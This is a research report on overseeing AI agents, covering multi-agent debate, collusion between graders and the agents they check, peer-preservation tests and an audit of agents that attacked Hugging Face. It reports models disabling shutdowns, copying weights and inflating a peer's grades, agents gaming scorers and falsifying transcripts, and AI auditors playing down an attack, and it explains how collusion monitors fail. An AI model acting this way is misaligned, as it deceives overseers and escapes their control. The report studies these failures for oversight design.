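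The average combines very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents, because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations in parallel. In a game based on Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for centralised teams. One agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the item in three steps. The teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

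### Debate or a simple vote

In a debate, all agents have the same role. Usually, several agents first answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasons and may revise its own. After one or more rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. If this works better than a single agent, the improvement may come from the discussion or only from the vote.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from that of voting by also counting the votes before any discussion. They tested teams of five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, with three patterns of communication and two, three or five rounds of debate.

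| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |

All of the gain came from voting, and discussion reduced it. Most of Qwen's loss from debate came from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and this form of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate and voting were level for Qwen (73.4% and 73.2%), while voting was still about two points ahead for Llama. So it is fairer to say that debate added nothing than that it did harm. Debate also takes more computation, since each agent has to answer several times.

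Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Suppose an agent's belief is made up of 6 counters for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round it adds one counter for every answer it sees. If it sees five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, it adds three right counters and two wrong ones on average, which leaves its belief at 9/15, still 60%. Its belief rises to 67% if four of the answers are right and falls to 47% if only one is, but these changes cancel out on average. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

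The model also suggests why debate can remove the benefit of voting. When five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because the five votes now express a single opinion.

However, the argument assumes that agents only count answers. If right answers tended to come with better reasons, and agents noticed, average accuracy would rise with each round. The theorem can't rule this out. The experiments are stronger evidence against it, because the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat. But these were small models, and debate did help somewhat when Choi and colleagues gave the agents different professions and asked medical questions.

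Choi and colleagues then tried to make the debate favour correct answers. When they locked an agent's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, but this requires the answer key. When agents held on to the majority's answer, or adopted it 30% of the time, the average was at most 76.3%, slightly below the vote without debate.

Agents in a debate also give more weight to whoever speaks last. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed only the order in which agents spoke and read one another's answers. Putting the agents with right answers last raised accuracy by about 23 points for one small Qwen model on two reasoning tasks, and by 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o-mini. Putting them first lowered accuracy. The last speaker has this advantage whether or not it is right, so a pipeline in which the critic always speaks last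 also gives extra weight to the critic's mistakes.

A designer who doesn't know the right answer can't deliberately put it last, so Zhang and colleagues instead put the agent whose answer had the most agreement last. This gained 8.8 points for the small Qwen model on logical deduction and 2 points for GPT-4o-mini. Since this method favours the most popular answer, a plain vote might achieve part of the same gain with less computation.

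### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of debate in 2018. Two equally able agents argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a human or a model, picks the winner. This is meant to let the judge supervise agents that know more than it does. Suppose one agent claims that a 400-page contract allows early cancellation. The judge can't read the whole contract, but if the other agent points to the clause that forbids cancellation, the judge only has to read that clause. This kind of debate works if false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

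Elasky and colleagues review the early tests of debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could see the text and the judge could not, but it helped less or not at all when the judge could see everything. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by giving the judge quotations from the text.

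Many of these tests compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single agent argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. That makes consultancy a weak baseline, since few real advisers are wrong that often.

Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, with or without a critic present. The critic was another copy of the same model and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

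| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

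With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to test. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. Since each pair met either both conditions or neither, these five pairs can't show whether one condition alone would be enough.

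The critic mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, judges did so 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a designer can ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

Judges who saw a good critique were accurate to within three points of the critic's own accuracy. If only accuracy mattered, one could drop the judge and follow the critic. The judge is still worth keeping because the critic may have goals other than accuracy, a possibility this experiment did not test.

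*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges were more accurate after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific and technological developments, such as past US policy on supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who talked with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

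These results support debate less strongly than the title suggests. The percentages match 38 and 53 right answers out of 92, and 53 out of 92 is consistent with chance. The debate group also started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The clearest success came from groups of people using weighted votes, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges had much higher initial accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Panels of model judges did not significantly improve on their initial accuracy. When identical models deliberated, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

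A critic helped capable model judges in Elasky and colleagues' tests more consistently than it helped people who read two confident accounts of aviation policy. This may be because the model judges could test objections about code and puzzles themselves, while the people had no sources to check objections against, although the judges and procedures also differed.

The weakest judges may do better with a co-operative procedure than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but the results of two stronger judges were 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

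Researchers have also begun to use debate to produce training rewards, so a judge's mistakes can affect how the debaters later behave. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026. In one, models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in the scoring than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

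## Can an overseer side with the agent it is meant to check?

Most of the experiments so far tested whether overseers could recognise mistakes. But an overseer helps only if it also reports the mistakes it recognises. It might keep quiet about them, either because it has an agreement with the agent it checks or to protect that agent.

### Three explanations for a missed fault

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the faults in most agents' code, but only 40% of those in one coder's. The reviewer and the coder may share a blind spot, since similar models make similar mistakes and judges overrate models that resemble them. They may have agreed that the reviewer will let faults through. Or the reviewer may be protecting the coder on its own initiative, without the coder knowing.

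The number of missed faults is the same in each case, and so is any error correlation calculated from it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the fundamental challenge in monitoring: shared training data and similar architectures can look like coordination. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the catch rate moves. One would expect roughly the following:

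| Change | Shared mistake | Agreement | Protection without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same code under a stranger's name | Stays at 40% | Rises if the reviewer relied on the name | Rises |
| Block messages between the two from the start | Stays at 40% | Rises if they needed messages to agree | Stays at 40% |
| Tell the reviewer that its report can't affect the coder | Stays at 40% | May rise | Rises |

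No single test is conclusive, because agents can collude without exchanging messages and a reviewer may recognise a coder's style. But if a reviewer regularly finds a fault when the code is attributed to a stranger and misses the same fault when it is attributed to the coder, lack of knowledge does not explain the misses.

The remedies differ too. For a shared mistake, the remedy is a checker that makes different errors or a test that runs the code. For an agreement between agents, it is cutting the channel between them or giving one of them a reason to break the agreement. For protection, it is hiding from the reviewer who wrote the code or what will happen to that agent. A reviewer from another developer may catch shared mistakes, but it won't help much against protection if it also protects other agents.

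### Tirole's model of supervisor and worker

Economists' standard model of secret agreements between an overseer and the person overseen dates from a 1986 article by Jean Tirole. Tirole explained the idea using a factory in an earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). The factory's owner, the principal, hires a worker and a supervisor. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, while the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

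If the supervisor and the worker can't make secret deals, the owner can pay the supervisor a flat wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can safely cut the worker's pay when the report is bad. But those pay cuts give the worker a reason to offer the supervisor a share of the pay that a clean report would save. In Tirole's example, the supervisor can always understate the number of faults, and nothing else reveals the quality in time. The reports therefore become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire a supervisor.

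The owner has more options if the supervisor can hide evidence of a fault but can't invent it, because the owner can then pay a reward for each proven fault. Suppose hiding a fault is worth 100 to the worker, and any secret payment loses half its value on the way, for instance because the worker has to pay in favours. The worker's best offer is worth 50 to the supervisor, so the reward for reporting must be more than 50. In general,

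reward for reporting > share of a secret payment that arrives × value of hiding the fault

*Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces the assumption of a fixed loss to a 1992 model by Tirole and attributes the loss to the supervisor's dislike of risk.

The owner could also reduce the temptation by making a fault cost the worker less. If it cost only 40, a reward just above 20 would be enough, but the worker would have less reason to avoid faults. Tirole concludes that the threat of collusion limits how strongly an organisation can reward or punish its members. He also argues that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

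A supervisor can accept a bribe to misreport a finding or to stop looking, two kinds of collusion that Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. With AI agents, the record of tool use helps to tell them apart because it shows whether a reviewer opened the files it approved.

Several of Tirole's assumptions fit AI agents well. A monitor usually knows more about the agent's work than the human does, the human can't check every report, and the report has consequences. Tirole also expected most secret transfers to take forms other than money. Two agents that review each other's code, for example, could exchange approvals.

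Tirole's assumptions about pay don't fit AI overseers well. A deployed AI model has no wage or bonus to lose. Developers can reward reporting during training, which changes how the model tends to behave later, but nobody can work out the required reward by estimating a bribe. Tirole also assumes that a supervisor on a flat wage has no reason to lie, because he doesn't care what happens to the worker. This is doubtful even for people, and Tirole himself cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state organisations mostly sided with their employees. If an AI overseer tends to protect other agents without receiving anything in return, a reward calculated from Tirole's formula won't be reliable.

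### Graders that protect another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models for this tendency: OpenAI's GPT-5.2; Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5; and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model played an agent at a fictional AI company and had a task concerning a second agent, the peer. Doing the task faithfully would lead to the peer's shutdown, and nobody told the model to prevent that.

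An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, describes the six scenarios. In the first, the model had to grade the peer on a year of financial results with steady losses, so an honest grade would be the lowest. In the second, it had to mark 20 of the peer's answers, which the experimenters had designed to fall below the pass mark. A third scenario gave the grader access to the shutdown settings, and a fourth compared graders that believed humans were watching with graders that believed humans were not. In the last two, the model managed files that included the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

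The experimenters also varied the model's relationship with its peer. The model learned about their past work together from a company file, from both the file and its own prompt, or from a memory summary. The record included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

All eight models protected peers in some way, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more often. The highest rates were for direct interference rather than grading. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when a peer was present, in 31% of runs compared with 1% without one.

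The grading results matter most for oversight, because an overseer needs the power to grade. Some models raised a failing peer's score above the threshold. The experimenters gave the models a scratch pad and told them that nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash used it to weigh scoring accurately against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro gave elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted that this would lift the peer over the threshold.

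A shared blind spot can't explain a case like that, because the grader treated the answers as wrong in its own notes. An agreement between the two can't explain it either, since the grader knew the peer only from records of past work. Most cases lack such clear notes, so the replication measures score inflation as a difference from a baseline, not as a raw rate. This should remove many ordinary marking mistakes from the count.

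Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would shut down a peer, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The replication describes refusal as a separate category, so readers can tell it apart from deception in the results. This addresses the objection that the research treats conscientious refusal as misconduct. Refusal and deception also have very different effects on oversight. After a refusal, the human knows that nobody has graded the peer and can give the job to someone else, but the human can't tell an inflated score from an accurate one just by looking at it.

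### How far to trust these results

The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed that protection exists and generally increases with the quality of the relationship. The rates are much less certain. With 50 runs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up, their results also differed from those they had published. The 99.7% rate may therefore apply to a version of the model that users no longer get.

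Critics have also questioned the experimental set-up. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays doubts reported by Axios that the models may have recognised a simulation and that the design may have shaped the result. Kahn describes a related Google DeepMind finding that models in earlier experiments had schemed to avoid their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed how important their goal was. Without that language, the scheming almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the file scenarios in two tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the peer's weights. The threat to the peer was still invented in these tests.

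The behaviour may also be role-play or imitation. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) suggests that models may have learned human loyalty from their training data, or that training them not to cause harm may have led them to treat deleting another model as harm. Kahn adds that Anthropic promises in Claude's constitution to try to preserve the weights of retired models, which could suggest to Claude that deletion is serious. Yujin Potter answered the critics on X: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation."

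The replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference in protection between the human and the AI peer. This is some evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but it fits both imitation of human loyalty and a general reluctance to cause harm. The replication also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through its later training. The rates of the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3% after the first stage of fine-tuning, 17.5% after the second and 15.1% in the finished model. The later stages therefore didn't create the behaviour in this model, but they made copying weights rarer and behaving well only when watched more common.

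Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism. That is true of the damage, since an inflated score misleads a human whether the grader was loyal or playing a part, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. In these scenarios the grader knew both its history with the peer and the consequence of a low score. Many real graders know neither, so the measured rates shouldn't be read as estimates for ordinary grading. Asking the grader to think harder is not a dependable remedy, since in the replication more reasoning made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less protective but Gemini 3 Flash more so.

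### What do collusion monitors detect?

If an overseer might collude, another monitor can watch for collusion. Some researchers have used probes of the agents' internal activity for this and reported almost perfect results. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) identifies three flaws in how researchers tested these probes.

Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In some committees, one or more members had secret instructions to steer the vote towards the option that the evidence did not support. The researchers measured a monitor's performance partly by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

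The first flaw is scoring a committee after its vote. A rule that checks only whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion, but it detects nothing before the vote, when an alarm could still prevent harm.

The second flaw is that every colluder in the earlier tests had been instructed to collude, while no honest agent had. A monitor could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A published type of probe could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

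The third flaw concerns comparisons with monitors that read only the public discussion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so such a monitor had little to find. The next table shows how many attempts each monitor caught before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Program that knows which option each agent argued for in public | 5% |
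| Published type of probe | 6% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the negative examples | 86% |

The first row is an upper limit only for monitors that use nothing but the agents' stated positions. Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a limit for text monitors in general, but two text monitors in the same table did four or five times better, so wording and tone evidently contain further clues.

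The 86% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the probe was mostly detecting the instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Such a probe could still be useful if an attacker had slipped an instruction to an agent without the operator's knowledge, but it can't show that the agent obeyed. An agent's stated plan doesn't show this either. *Colosseum* (2026) reports "collusion on paper", where agents plan in their messages to collude but often don't act on the plan.

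The probe trained on free choices comes closer to detecting a decision, and it still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction. With a catch rate of 45%, however, it would be hard to use where collusion is rare. If one committee in 1,000 colludes, then among 100,000 committees the probe would catch 45 of the 100 that collude and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

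Researchers have barely tested these monitors on collusion that arises without instructions. On published examples of agents that colluded openly without being told to, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier of the agents' words reached 0.89. Such collusion also happens outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents, for example, organised themselves on a message board before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Reading the agents' messages is the obvious first step in detecting this kind of collusion.

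### Does it help to tell agents they are being watched?

A monitor might deter collusion even if it detects little. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this in a simulated market. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, without communicating. The measure of collusion is

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

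It is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms together earn as much as a monopoly.

| Instruction to the agents | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| The same, and your behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| The same, and your thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| The same, and both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
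| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |

Telling the agents that someone would monitor their behaviour lowered the gain by about a third, but the 95% intervals, from 20 runs, are wide enough that the drop could be chance. Telling them that someone would monitor their thoughts made no difference. Instructing them to avoid collusion reduced profit, but customers paid more than before because the agents had become worse at setting prices. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, followed such instructions better.

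The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about Song's advice to monitor models' reasoning. The researchers could move the profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78 by altering the DeepSeek model's internal activity, but another copy of the model, which read the agents' written reasoning, put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout. Seven other judge models were no better at noticing the change. Gemini 3 Pro's notes on protecting its peer were revealing, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence of honesty.

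These results come from rival firms, so they apply only loosely to an overseer and the agent it checks. Warnings also made colluders harder to detect in Mohsin and Rahman's committees. When agents learned that a monitor was reading their internal activity, its catch rate fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when colluders were also instructed to evade it. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss.

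### Remedies from human institutions

People have long experience of preventing collusion, and Idowu and colleagues list measures that AI developers might borrow from it. Few of these measures are supported by evidence from language models. They cite an experiment by Keppo and colleagues (2025) in which having more agents and more varied models reduced collusion among language models. They also describe a test by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which large enough penalties almost eliminated collusion, but the agents were simple pricing algorithms. In the DeepSeek market, a "warden" that could fine the firms lowered the profit gain only from 0.44 to 0.39. This was a weak test of penalties, because the warden was another copy of the same model and its fines came to a few per cent of profits.

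Rewards for reporting collusion are still mostly proposals. Cartel law offers immunity to the first firm that confesses, and Idowu and colleagues describe a proposed version for pricing algorithms. They also warn that agents could file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. Tirole's formula avoids the problem of false reports only by assuming that a supervisor can't invent evidence. A model rewarded for every alarm during training would learn to raise alarms, so developers would have to reward only those that a reliable check confirms.

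Another proposal in the mapping is to rotate the overseers, the agents they work with or the versions of the models. Among people, rotation breaks up relationships. Replacing one copy of a model with another removes the memory of working together, but it doesn't remove the tendency to protect peers if that tendency is in the weights. The peer-preservation experiments give indirect evidence that removing the memory would help, since models protected peers with good records more than peers with bad ones. It would not be enough, because they also protected peers with bad records.

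Agents should also not choose their own reviewers. In the simulation described in *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, agents that sabotaged code asked other saboteurs to review it in 29 to 39% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance, according to MATS, a research training programme.

Separation of duties looks more promising, although Idowu and colleagues cite no test of it on overseers. They recommend that whoever trains the agents should not also control the thresholds for detecting collusion. The same principle applies to the overseer's permissions. A grader doesn't need access to shutdown settings or another model's weights, and without it the grader can't take the actions for which Potter and colleagues found the highest rates. Removing permissions can't prevent dishonest grades. To address those, a designer can hide the peer's identity and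 history, have the grader mark each answer separately, and let a program add up the marks and compare the total with the threshold. The grader then doesn't know which model it is grading or what would happen to that model if it scored badly. Potter and colleagues' scenarios would be a good test of this arrangement.

An independent audit can catch inflated grades whatever caused them. Suppose a grader inflates 10 of 100 evaluations, and an auditor who always marks correctly rechecks a random 5% of them. The auditor has about a 40% chance of finding at least one inflated grade, which rises to about 89% if it rechecks 20%. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, studied a similar safeguard, in which outside watchdogs can challenge a regulator that may have come to identify with the industry it regulates. These odds don't hold if the auditor also protects the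 peer, and all eight models that Potter and colleagues tested were capable of doing so. A program should therefore do the rechecking when there is a reliable answer key. Otherwise, the auditor should at least receive the answers without the first grade, the peer's name or any mention of what a failing score would mean.

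## How well did AI auditors investigate other AI agents?

An auditor is a monitor that reviews the record of what other agents did. Ideally, it has no information about whom it is judging or what depends on its verdict. In the summer of 2026, three human investigators had to use AI auditors without those safeguards. The auditors read the suspects' reasoning at length, and they were copies of a model that had taken part in the misconduct.

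### The incident and the investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could fool the scorer. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

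Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

Human auditors can also depend on the organisation they audit. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

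*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. Each investigator would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day to finish in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these agents managed sub-agents that had sub-agents of their own. The work used about $400,000 in credits supplied by OpenAI.

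Much of the work consisted of sweeps, in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript, section by section, for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, sometimes sent sub-agents back to the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The humans read these write-ups and checked selected passages.

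The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full collection, and the auditors produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The humans did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the sweeps, including one on how agents evaded automated security checks.

### Why the humans deferred to weaker judges

Wijk and colleagues considered the auditors significantly less reliable than human researchers, with worse judgement, but still had to defer to them substantially. In Ned Hall's terms, the auditors were database-experts, because they had read far more of the evidence, while the humans were the better analysts. There was too much evidence to use the usual remedy of showing it to the better analyst, and the auditors chose most of the passages that the humans saw. The humans could correct an auditor's misinterpretation of a passage, but they couldn't correct the omission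 of one that nobody had pointed out.

Deferring to an auditor was safest where the humans could check the result. To find out whether their collection of transcripts was nearly complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an auditor look for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more. A person can confirm a match by reading that part of the transcript.

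The auditors also helped reconstruct when each action happened, since the transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times. The investigators tested the reconstruction method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the surrounding ones. The median error was about 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, which broadly confirmed the method.

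There was no such test for questions about motives, or about which events mattered most. Delegated reading has another drawback, which the writer Robin Sloan points out. A model reading documents to answer a set of questions answers only those, while a person reading them also thinks of new ones. For example, some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, but the first search for deception missed this. The investigators added a sweep for falsified records only on their third visit, after follow-up work had turned up examples. Auditors can search without a fixed question, but when the investigators asked one to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up.

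### What the auditors got wrong

One auditor missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the human investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors but expect that others remain.

The sweeps also produced false alarms and misses. One sweep for agents that had considered alerting humans to the misconduct returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The sweep for falsified records found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, but it missed falsification by the agent that had founded the message board, so the true share is probably higher. The investigators saw only falsifications that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones.

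Some results depended heavily on how the auditor interpreted its instructions. One classifier labeled 20% of the agents as having shown clear interest in falsifying their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of interference with the scorer. Another investigator would need the same definitions to expect to reproduce either figure.

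Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, found that the auditors' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, and he half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". An auditor could read only a tiny fraction of the evidence at once, and he suspects that auditors also had trouble getting useful analysis from their sub-agents. Much like the humans, the top-level auditor therefore depended on summaries from agents whose work it could not fully check.

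The investigators learned several central parts of the story only on their third visit, some of them on its last day. The AI auditors were only partly to blame. On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They received a nearly complete set only for the third visit.

### "Approval from the board"

The auditors also made a more systematic mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

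In the clearest case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The auditor that reported this did not clearly say that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues considered its account substantially misleading.

Another auditor reviewed the behaviour and was further off. It suggested that the original account may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because the attacker had approval from the "board". That approval had come from other agents on the message board. The reviewer added that, as far as the attacker knew, it may also have had the repository owner's approval. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job.

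The reviewer treated the agreement of peers as authority, even though the agents on the board had none under OpenAI's chain of command. Their approval was evidence only that they were working with the attacker.

The review was also a poor second opinion, because both auditors were presumably copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and both relied on a record that described events in the attacker's terms. Their verdicts differed in severity, but both were too mild, so a human who saw only the verdicts would have underestimated how serious the behaviour was. The investigators avoided this because they looked at the behaviour themselves.

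Wijk and colleagues did not see either auditor plainly lie and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception. The auditors may have absorbed the attacker's reasoning after reading so much of it. A tendency to protect other agents, or a general reluctance to accuse anyone, could have produced the same accounts. Giving the transcript to another developer's model, or presenting the same actions as a human intruder's, would help separate these explanations.

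This habit could bias the investigation's findings beyond this one episode. For example, the sweeps suggested that agents very rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by humans, but that is less reassuring if the auditors tended to interpret the agents' reasoning charitably. The investigators also worried that the auditors may have exaggerated how impressive and well co-ordinated the agents were, which would make the incident look worse than it was.

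### Could the auditors have lied?

The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that did the auditing were separate from those that joined the attack, but whatever in the model's training led the attacking copies to take part could also have affected the auditors. Wijk and colleagues add that reading so many transcripts of agents helping one another might have made collusion more salient to the auditors.

The investigators did not notice the AI auditor lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that they did not believe the auditor had deceived them but could not confirm this. Greenblatt also saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the auditors, which he counts as one of the advantages that future investigators may not have.

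Wijk and colleagues are less confident in their account of this incident than in their accounts of simpler ones. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the auditors' errors. But the auditors made the work much faster, and no human team could have done a similar investigation in the time available. The humans had to choose between an imperfect account and hardly any account, so deferring to the auditors was sensible, although doing so doesn't make any particular finding more reliable.

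### Tests with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of what the agents did in July, so nobody can calculate how much the auditors missed. For that, one needs transcripts that people have already labelled. METR (2025) built such a collection, called MALT, from 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. It covers two main kinds of misconduct:

- Reward hacking means exploiting a task or its scoring in an unintended way, for instance by tampering with the scoring program instead of solving the problem.
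- Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can, for instance to hide a dangerous skill.

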